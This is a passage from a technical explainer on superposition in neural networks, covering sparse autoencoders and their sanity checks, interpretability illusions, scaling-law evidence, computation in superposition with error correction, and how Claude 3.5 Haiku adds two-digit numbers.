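| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

All three autoencoders used fewer than 300 entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain science, tourist attractions or errors in code. Many respond to the same concept in several languages. Some also respond to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on activations from text. These entries are therefore unlikely to track only particular words.

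Templeton and colleagues checked descriptions of the dictionary's entries by asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each description fitted the text that activated the entry, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this in detail for only four entries, chosen because they were easy to describe, so the ratings do not represent the dictionary as a whole.

The researchers also ran steering tests, in which they changed an entry's value while Claude was running. Claude's output changed in ways that fitted the entry's description, including for entries related to deception, flattery and bias. These tests are stronger evidence than a list of matching texts because they show that the direction affects what the model does. The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of such entries, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also said they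 had no rigorous way to tell whether the entries faithfully captured Claude's computations.

### Why a large dictionary does not prove superposition

A dictionary with millions of entries does not show that a layer stores millions of features, because researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, and the penalty on values can favor having more entries than the network has features.

The three-unit layer from the first section shows why. Its directions for French text, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and for questions, (0.8, −0.6, 0), are at right angles. A French question with a value of 5 for each feature has the activation vector (7, 1, 0), whose length is about 7.07. An autoencoder with one entry for each feature needs two values of 5 to rebuild this vector, so its penalty is 10λ. If it has a third entry that points along (7, 1, 0), it needs only a single value of 7.07, and the penalty falls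 to 7.07λ. Training will therefore favour a separate entry for French questions if they are common and the dictionary has room.

The new entry would have a clear description and respond only to matching texts. Steering with it would probably make the model write French questions. Yet the network in this example has only two features in this plane, and they do not overlap. Good descriptions and successful steering are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary's entries are distinct features of the network.

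*Feature splitting* causes a similar problem. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well even when it divides one of the network's features into several entries. This is especially likely when the feature is curved. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten entries covered different ranges of a single quantity, the number of characters in a line.

The narrower entries in large dictionaries may also be real features. Larger Pythia models seem to divide some features among their own neurons, even without an autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries to get their own entry, so some of the growth in entries seems to come from new concepts. These findings don't show how much, so the number of entries is a poor estimate of the number of features.

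An autoencoder may also miss features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and researchers sometimes call this remainder "dark matter". The penalty can cause part of it. If a single entry is active with true value f, training chooses the estimate z that minimises (f − z)² + λz, which gives z = f − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every active entry, even when its direction is exactly right.

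The rest could be features too rare for the dictionary to have included, in which case the dictionary is too small. It could also be structure that no sum of a few directions fits, which a larger dictionary would not fully capture. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish these cases or show how much the remainder matters to the model. A more direct test of how much it matters is to replace the activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

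### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first made artificial data with known features, placing 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and activating about 20 features at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with as many dictionary entries as there were features.

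When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active entries per input, found 99.9% of the features.

Interference in this layer was high, typically √(20/100), or about 0.45, by the formula from an earlier section, compared with 0.125 in the example with 4,096 dimensions. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other autoencoders had learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

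In a more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on only one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. If autoencoders trained on real models behave similarly, one that explains 65% or 70% of the variance could be missing most of the model's features.

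For real activations nobody knows the right answer, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They used layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the dictionary directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's directions were random and fixed while the dictionary learned. A softer version let each dictionary direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point was at least 0.8. The main results, for about 160 active entries unless stated otherwise, were:

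- **Reconstruction.** A normal autoencoder explained 85% of the variance and the softer version 79%. With fixed random directions in the dictionary or the encoder, the figure was 58% or 60%.
- **Descriptions.** One language model described each entry, and another used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated it. The guesses were right 90% of the time for normal entries and 88% for the softer version, where chance would give 50%. With a random encoder, about 30% of the entries scored above 70%.
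- **Detecting a concept with one entry.** With 225 active entries, normal dictionaries and fixed random ones both reached an accuracy of 70%. With a random encoder it was 65%.
- **Editing facts.** The researchers swapped entries to make a model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it says people speak there. With 160 or more active entries, normal autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 and fixed random dictionaries 0.57 to 0.62. The softer version scored up to 0.78, which it reached with 320 active entries.

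Geometry makes the near ties somewhat less surprising. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The softer version can therefore learn a good deal about the network's features while staying close to its random start. The fixed random dictionaries can't adjust their directions in this way, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Even they had a trained encoder, which could learn when to activate each entry.

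That defence fails for the test with a single entry, in which fixed random directions did as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will always contain some that happen to correlate with a given concept. They conclude that the tests are inadequate, not that sparse autoencoders do not work, and this seems right. A new dictionary should at least beat partly random ones by a clear margin.

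### Coherent patterns in random directions

People can also see meaning where there is little. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768-unit last layer of the language model BERT. The Quora questions that most strongly activated one unit were all about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were just as clearly about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

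The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

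The similar results for units and random directions are unsurprising, since single units have no special status in a transformer's residual stream. The fact that random directions gave clear patterns at all is more worrying.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same small cluster and share a topic. The topic changes from one collection of text to another because different collections occupy different regions of activation space. The judges also varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

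The same study found evidence of directions with a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection by a unit's activation, divided them into five groups, and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. For about 0.8% of unit-word pairs, the count rose steadily with activation in all four collections, and for another 0.8% it fell steadily in all four. If the trends in different collections were unrelated, the rates within each collection imply that only about 0.06% of pairs would rise in all four or fall in all four. The relations were also spread across many units. For example, the frequency of the word "can" changed steadily along 120 of the 768 units.

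The illusion is therefore a strong objection to inferring a meaning from a few top examples from one source, but a weaker one to studies that use varied text and examine the whole range of activations. Autoencoder entries are also inactive on most tokens, so researchers can check a description against texts that do not activate them. But some entries from the random encoders of Korznikov and colleagues passed this check too, so a random baseline is still needed.

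### Evidence from scaling

Evidence also comes from *scaling laws*, the regular patterns in which language models' loss falls as the models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain these patterns. This evidence does not require identifying hidden features.

They trained small networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features that differed in how often they occurred. By changing how training adjusts the length of the weight vectors, they could make a network store few features or nearly all of them. This let them compare two cases:

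1. **Without superposition**, a network with m dimensions stores the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a greater than 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). The rate therefore depends on the data.
2. **With strong superposition**, the network stores all the features and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. This holds for many different frequency patterns unless they are very uneven (a greater than about 1.5).

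Both predictions largely held in the trained networks. To apply them to language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. The last step of a language model compares its activation vector with one direction per token, and the vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens is much larger than the number of dimensions. Token frequencies follow the pattern above with *a* close to 1.

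With such frequencies and 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the total frequency of the ignored tokens by only about 18%. Under strong superposition, the same doubling should halve the part of the loss that depends on width.

The researchers examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^b, where m is the model's width, and found b = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width reduces that term by about 47%. Published results for the Chinchilla family imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The squared overlaps between the token directions also fell roughly as 1/m.

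The exponent is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than to the alternative, but other explanations could produce a similar value. If m units make independent errors, the averaging law also gives a squared error proportional to 1/m, and an earlier theory of scaling used this argument. Liu and colleagues reply that this argument applies mainly to networks with more capacity than necessary. Wider models usually also have more layers, and the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors due to limited depth fall at a similar rate, but they did not measure this.

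The match in the overlaps is also weak evidence on its own, because random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too. Most importantly, the study measured overlaps only in the output layer, with tokens as the features. A language model has to give every token a direction there, so overlap is unavoidable. This does not show that the number of abstract features in the middle layers similarly exceeds the number of dimensions.

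### What each line of evidence establishes

Superposition, as defined earlier, requires that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover the features. A claim about how a network works requires more evidence. Shi and colleagues rank such claims from a feature being present in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale, and stronger claims require an intervention.

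| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Many single neurons have no single meaning | Whether any feature directions overlap |
| Sparse probing | A few polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase, while some broad features have nearly dedicated neurons | Whether later layers read the phrase neurons in the same way |
| Word senses | Word vectors contain many more meaningful directions than dimensions | Whether the activations of language models have the same structure |
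| Sparse autoencoders | Many directions track recognisable concepts and affect the output | How many features there are, and whether the entries match them |
| Scaling | Token directions overlap, and loss falls with width at about the rate this predicts | Whether overlap causes the fall, and what happens in the middle layers |

Superposition is well supported for word vectors and the output layer, where researchers know or can check what the features are. It is a plausible hypothesis for the middle layers of language models, and the "social security" neurons are the most direct evidence for it discussed here. None of these studies gives a reliable count of the features in a middle layer.

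## Computing with overlapping features

A layer can store features just by adding up their directions, but a network also has to compute new features from the ones it already represents. For example, recalling that Michael Jordan played basketball requires detecting his first name and surname together, because "Michael" could also refer to Michael Phelps and "Jordan" to the country. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, detecting both is a logical AND.

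No weighted sum of two features gives their AND. The word "Jordan" would raise such a sum by the same amount whatever the first name is, whereas the AND should rise only if the first name is "Michael". A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 gets it right, because

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is 1 if both features are 1 and is 0 otherwise. But this takes one neuron per pair, and n features have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand features. *Computation in superposition* means computing more nonlinear functions, such as ANDs, than a layer has neurons.

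It is harder to make the ANDs share neurons than to make the stored vector wide enough. Li and colleagues calculated how wide the vector must be if each pair of features has its own readout neuron, which adds the readings of the two features and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold of about 1.5. With random directions and 64 of 100,000 features active, their asymptotic formulas give roughly 12,000 to 16,000 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on how strictly one counts errors. That is enough to read nearly five billion ANDs, but only with one readout neuron for each.

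### Universal AND, step by step

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to share them. Their task, *universal AND*, is to make the AND of every pair of n on/off features available to a linear decoder. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with a small probability q.
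2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron's output is then the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none is active, so it fires when two or more are active.
3. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both features.

When a neuron fires, it shows that at least two features in its subset are active, but not which ones. Suppose ten neurons have both "French" and "question" in their subsets, one of the ten also has "cooking", and none has "dog".

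| Active features | Neuron with cooking | Each of the other nine | Average | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French, question, cooking | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| French, cooking | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cooking, dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a French recipe, the neuron whose subset includes "cooking" wrongly outputs 1, as it would for a French question. The other nine output 0, so the average is 0.1, and a threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer. This works because the ten subsets differ. If all ten included "cooking", the average would be 1 and the answer would be wrong.

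A layer of 1,000 neurons with q = 0.1 shows the same effect at a larger scale. Each pair shares about 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 neurons. With 100 features, the layer serves 4,950 pairs, about five per neuron. If three features are active, the reading for a pair is typically

- 1.1 ± 0.1 if both of its features are active, because the third active feature also reaches a tenth of the shared neurons,
- 0.2 ± 0.13 if one is active, because two other active features can each cause false alarms,
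- 0.03 ± 0.06 if neither is active, because a false alarm then takes two other active features in the same subset.

Averaging over more neurons would reduce the scatter but not the typical false reading of 0.2, which depends on the connection density q. Halving the false reading requires halving q, which leaves a pair sharing a quarter as many neurons. Restoring the original number takes a layer four times as wide, so the required width grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

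Random connections can also leave a pair of features with no shared neuron to read from. In the layer of 1,000 neurons, this happens to a given pair with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 features, probably no pair is affected, but with 1,000 features, about 22 of the 499,500 pairs would be. To protect every pair, Hänni and colleagues set q to log² n/√m, which gives each pair about log⁴ n shared neurons.

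### How large the logarithms are

For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order

log⁸ n / ε²

is enough to read every AND to within ε on every allowed input. As n grows, this becomes vanishingly small compared with the number of pairs. At realistic sizes the picture is different. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, the eighth power of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so sharing would save a factor of 20 at best, and an allowed error of 0.1 would multiply the width by 100 and more than cancel the saving. Natural logarithms would give about 1.3 × 10⁹ instead, and the theorem does not specify the constant that would decide between such figures. It shows that sharing wins eventually but is no guide to the size of a practical layer. The example with 1,000 neurons gets by with far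 fewer because it accepts occasional errors.

The theorem also assumes that each feature has its own input. If the features are in superposition, each neuron's inputs contain interference, and the neuron adds up the errors from all the features in its subset, including the inactive ones. The width in the paper's theorem then rises to order √n/ε², times logarithmic factors. The abstract gives the more conservative figure of n^(2/3).

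A linear decoder that can read the ANDs can also read other logical functions. "French or question" is x₁ + x₂ minus the AND, and "exactly one of the two" is x₁ + x₂ minus twice the AND. A bias of −2 instead of −1 gives ANDs of three features, and combinations of larger ANDs can represent any small logic circuit.

### How errors grow, and how rounding stops them

A reading of 1.1 instead of 1 does little harm if the network computes nothing further from it. If a later layer uses it to compute more ANDs, the error enters many new sums. Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer doubled it, an error of 0.02 would grow to 0.64 after five layers, which is too large to tell 0 from 1.

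Because the correct values are only 0 and 1, a network can round. Two ReLU neurons are enough to clean up one reading x:

2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75).

The rounding function outputs 0 for readings up to 0.25 and 1 for readings of 0.75 or more. It maps 0.1 to 0, 0.6 to 0.7, and 1.1 to 1. Each rounding removes errors smaller than 0.25, so they don't accumulate.

The *correction layer* of Hänni and colleagues also shares neurons between features, because using two neurons per feature would defeat the purpose of superposition. It assigns each feature to a random set of neurons with weights of +1 or −1. Few features are active, so the correct input to most neurons is −1, 0 or 1, and rounding the actual input to one of these values removes small errors. Two active features sometimes share a neuron, but averaging over a feature's other neurons reduces the resulting error, as it does for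 the ANDs.

Rounding fails if too many small errors enter one neuron. Suppose each feature uses about √m of the m neurons, so that each neuron serves about n/√m features. If every reading has an error of about 1/√m with a random sign, the errors in one neuron add up to about

√(n/√m) × 1/√m = √(n/m^1.5).

This stays small only if n is well below m^1.5, which is about 262,000 for 4,096 neurons. Hänni and colleagues give the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, for their correction layer. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can emulate a deep logic circuit with n gates per layer, using a width of about n^(2/3)k², times logarithmic factors. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. As Shi and colleagues note, the published argument is only a proof sketch.

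Correction also needs a gap between the values that mean "absent" and those that mean "present". Hänni and colleagues give the example of a point in a square, where one feature is being in the right half and another is being in the upper half. For each feature, a straight line perfectly separates the points that have it from those that don't. But points can lie arbitrarily close to that line, so no single layer with finite weights can make the AND of the two features linearly separable. A feature may therefore be unusable for further computation even if a probe can classify it without error.

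### Looking for correction in language models

If language models correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have little effect on later layers. Earlier experiments found such *activation plateaus*, but a network could be robust for many reasons. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a more specific prediction. A model should respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features, because the mixture looks like interference, which error correction should suppress.

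Researchers rotated activation vectors at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which this response crossed a threshold, first along each direction and then along mixtures of the two. They summarised the result with an exponent, which is 2 if only the overall size of the change matters after each direction is scaled by its own threshold angle, and higher if mixtures need a larger change to cross the threshold.

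The candidate feature directions came from pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The exponent averaged 2.42 over 318 pairs of these directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between unrelated prompts. Five other models gave similar results. When the researchers gradually rotated the candidate directions towards random ones, the exponent fell towards 2.

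The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.4, an even mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a change along one direction. In a small denoising network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, so the mixture had to be 12% to 15% larger. The exponent was only 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, so poorly estimated directions could explain the weaker effect in language models.

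Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a model might instead pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating features separately. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. The study shows that language models treat some directions specially, which correction requires, but it does not identify a layer that does the rounding.

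### A lower limit on computing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features can take far more neurons than representing them. They considered lists of n′ ANDs, each of a chosen pair of inputs, and asked how large a network must be if a suitable choice of weights can make it compute any such list. The argument is a count:

1. With the same weights, a network always gives the same outputs. Two different lists therefore need different weights.
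2. The same n′ ANDs can appear in n′! different orders, so the weights must have at least n′! possible settings. That takes log₂(n′!) bits, or roughly n′ log₂ n′.
3. A fixed number of layers with m neurons each has on the order of m² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the width m must therefore be at least of order √(n′ log n′).

By contrast, representing n′ outputs takes only about log n′ dimensions if few are active at once. The table compares the two for a single square layer with 8 bits per weight. The representation figures use the guarantee for random directions from an earlier section, assuming one output is active at a time and allowing an error of at most 1/2.

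| Outputs | Dimensions sufficient to represent them | Neurons necessary to compute any ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 220 | about 1,500 |
| 1 trillion | about 440 | about 2.2 million |

The count does not depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected. A more careful version of the argument also covers networks that err on a fixed fraction, below half, of the inputs used in the proof. More layers or more bits per weight would reduce the necessary width.

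Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √n′ log n′ neurons and both inputs and outputs in superposition. For inputs that affect few outputs, each output has a "channel", a small set of neurons that overlaps with other outputs' channels, and the network routes the inputs that affect that output through it. Inputs that affect many outputs need other methods. Thresholding the results gives exactly 0 or 1, so such networks can be chained without accumulating errors. The design assumes that only a few inputs are active. For k active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log n.

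The lower limit applies to a network that must be able to compute *any* list in the family, not to a network for one particular function. Universal AND always computes the same n(n − 1)/2 ANDs, so its weights do not have to encode which ANDs to compute, and its width can fall below √(n′ log n′) without contradicting the limit. Similarly, a million ANDs that follow a regular pattern may need very few weights.

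Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on how far developers can compress a language model without losing abilities. A trained model computes one particular function, so this limit follows only if the model's features depend on one another about as arbitrarily as in a random list of ANDs. This may be roughly true of memorised facts, but the theorem does not show it.

### What random and trained layers do

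These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A network may not have to learn universal AND, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases already makes every AND readable. To read a pair, the decoder adds the outputs of the neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. The two groups cancel on average unless both features are active, in which case weights of the same sign reinforce each other and the first group responds more strongly. The remaining error is of order 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors.

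A probe may therefore find the AND of two features, or "exactly one of the two", in a language model that never uses it.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND, with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. Newgas weighted the examples so that pairs with no, one or two active members counted equally. The trained networks connected every neuron to every input with a substantial weight, instead of using the sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

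For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are as follows.

| Active inputs | A: both weights 0.1 | B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: both −0.25 | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
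| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs disturb each neuron, but the decoder averages over all the neurons in each group. In the sparse design, each neuron receives less interference, but each pair has far fewer neurons to average. Newgas estimates, using several approximations, that the squared error is of order k²/m for the dense design and k/√m, divided by a logarithmic factor, for the sparse one. The dense design is therefore better when few inputs are active. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks did not compute the AND and instead output roughly 0.4 for each active member of the pair.

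The dense solution appeared even when the layer had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Penalties on large weights may contribute, since they favour spreading a computation over many small weights. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar readout with a somewhat higher loss, so much of what training did was refine what random weights already provide.

### The compressed-computation dispute

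Another series of experiments tested whether 50 neurons can learn to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, using a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. The features are usually zero and otherwise take random values between −1 and 1. Each feature has a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, to which the network adds the output of its 50 neurons.

A network without superposition can handle 50 of the 100 features perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error. The natural interpretation, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), is that the network seems to use several shared neurons for each feature.

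Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each feature's reading from the residual stream contains small amounts of the other features. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling this mixture, which does not require computing any additional ReLUs. In effect, their task is to produce

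ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the unwanted mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network first trained with mixing also reverted to the simple solution as soon as training continued without it, so mixing was needed to keep the better solution as well as to find it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to about 0.03. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network, so the mechanism is not fully clear. Even so, the original result is no longer good evidence for computation in superposition.

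In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. Networks trained on this task with squared error handle only half of the 100 features, while those trained with higher powers of the error handle all of them. Heimersheim is an author of all three main papers in this dispute, so it largely consists of researchers correcting and extending their own work.

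An example shows why the power matters. Suppose one neuron can either serve one of two features perfectly, leaving errors of 0 and 1, or serve both with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 without sharing and 1.28 with it. The fourth powers add up to 1 without sharing and about 0.82 with it, so sharing gives the lower total. In the experiments, every tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

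The network trained on the fourth power uses a fairly regular code. Each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34, to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons, and weights close to zero to the others. Between 10 and 12 features share each neuron. The decoder nearly inverts this code. When the researchers moved the activations for one feature onto the neurons of another, the decoder's largest output switched to the second feature in every case they tested, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature.

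If we know which neurons each feature uses, we can approximate the trained network's weights with three numbers: one weight for a feature's own neurons, one for all others, and a scale for the decoder. This approximation comes within 13% of the trained network's loss, while the solution that handles only half the features has 28 times the trained network's loss. Codes designed by hand did about as well as the three-number approximation, as long as the sets of neurons overlapped as little as possible.

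Because its features overlap, the network shrinks all its outputs, so a feature with value 1 comes out at about 0.81. This makes the outputs for active features less accurate, but it also reduces the false outputs for inactive features, which are far more numerous.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce computation in superposition with a sparse code like that of Hänni and colleagues. However, the network has only one layer and no correction step, and it handles continuous values instead of on/off features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a related effect of the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, the interference in the best linear readout was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum, compared with 19 to 32 times the minimum for squared error.

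Squared error does not always prevent sharing. Newgas also used a loss based on squared errors, but gave extra weight to the rare examples with active pairs, and those networks shared all their neurons. Whether training favours sharing thus depends on the task and on how the loss weights errors. Developers usually train language models to predict the next token, using a different loss, so we cannot infer from these small networks which solution a language model reaches.

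## How imprecise parts produce a precise answer

A correction layer can turn a reading of 0.9 or 1.1 back into 1, but only if the errors are small. A network with much cruder parts can still reach an exact answer by averaging many estimates, combining different partial clues, and making a final choice that discards the remaining errors.

Suppose the right answer to a question is the whole number 95, and each unit estimates it with a typical error of 5, independently of the others. By the averaging law, the mean of 1,600 such units has a typical error of 5/40 = 0.125. If the output has to be a whole number, rounding the mean to the nearest one gives exactly 95 unless the mean is off by more than 0.5. That is four times its typical error, which happens about once in 16,000 cases if the errors are normally distributed. This method works only if the errors differ between units and the possible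 answers are further apart than the errors that remain after averaging.

Combining clues takes far fewer units. If another part of the network reliably detects that the answer ends in 5, the remaining candidates are ten apart, so the mean can be off by almost 5 and still be closest to the right one. The mean of 16 units has a typical error of 1.25, which makes them as reliable as 1,600 were before. The clues have to rule out different wrong answers. Detecting that the answer is odd would add nothing, because every number ending in 5 is odd.

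### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann combined averaging with a threshold in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), which asks how to build a reliable machine from parts that fail at random. One of his basic parts, the *majority organ*, takes three on/off inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. If the three inputs should agree, and each is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability

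3η² − 2η³.

An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8% after one round of such votes, to 0.23% after two and to 0.0016% after three. The majority organs can also fail. If each fails with a probability ε below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error rate slightly above ε, at about 10% for ε = 8%. If ε is above 1/6, the error rate approaches 50% as the voting is repeated.

Building every stage in triplicate is impractical because the number of parts triples with each step of the computation. A 160-step computation would need about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts. Von Neumann instead replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same message. In the version he worked out numerically, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on, "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a failure.

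Each operation on bundles has two stages. The first performs the logic and can add together the errors of the incoming bundles. The second restores the signal by shuffling the wires and combining them in small groups, which brings more of the wires into agreement with the majority. With majority organs, a bundle that enters this second stage with 10% of its wires wrong leaves with about 2.8% wrong.

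Shuffling the wires keeps the errors within each group independent. If the same three wires were always grouped together, two wrong wires would outvote the correct one every time, and the error would persist.

With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann's formula gives these failure rates:

| Wires in a bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3% |
| 5,000 | about 6 in a million |
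| 10,000 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Increasing the number of wires from 1,000 to 10,000 only makes the fraction that are on about three times as precise. With a threshold, however, this greatly improves reliability, because the error needed to cause a failure rises from about two standard deviations to more than six, and errors that large are extremely rare.

The bundles still have to be large. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. The design also fails if the parts have an error rate above about 1%, no matter how large the bundles are. According to McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

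All the wires in one of these bundles carry the same message. *Reliable computation in the presence of noise* (Winograd and Cowan, 1963) describes a distributed alternative based on error-correcting codes, in which each part contributes to several computations and each computation involves several parts. For example, protecting four on/off signals takes twelve wires if each signal is triplicated, but only seven with a Hamming code, four for the signals and three for checks. Each check indicates whether an odd number of signals in a certain group of three is on. Any single faulty wire produces its own pattern of failed checks, so a decoder can find and correct it.

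*Computation in the Presence of Noise*, a report from Cowan's group at MIT, states that machines built from unreliable parts can make errors arbitrarily rare and still devote a fixed fraction of their capacity to useful work. However, each part has a more complicated job, so the result depends on complicated parts not failing much more often than simple ones.

Training can produce codes of this kind without a designer. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) made the hidden units of small networks unreliable during training, and the networks developed error-correcting schemes. But units in an ordinary trained network don't fail at random, so their errors may not be independent in the way these designs require.

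### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining partial clues, much as in the example with 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model answered the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They first approximated Haiku's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then worked out which features influenced which others on this prompt.

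The main features form two paths:

- The rough path starts with features for numbers of about the right size. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path starts with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any window of fewer than ten consecutive whole numbers contains at most one of them. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 96, the only candidate is 95. Neither clue is enough alone, since the window contains nine numbers and twenty of the possible sums from 0 to 198 end in 5. The window must contain the correct sum. If it ran from 84 to 92, the result would be 85, which is ten too low.

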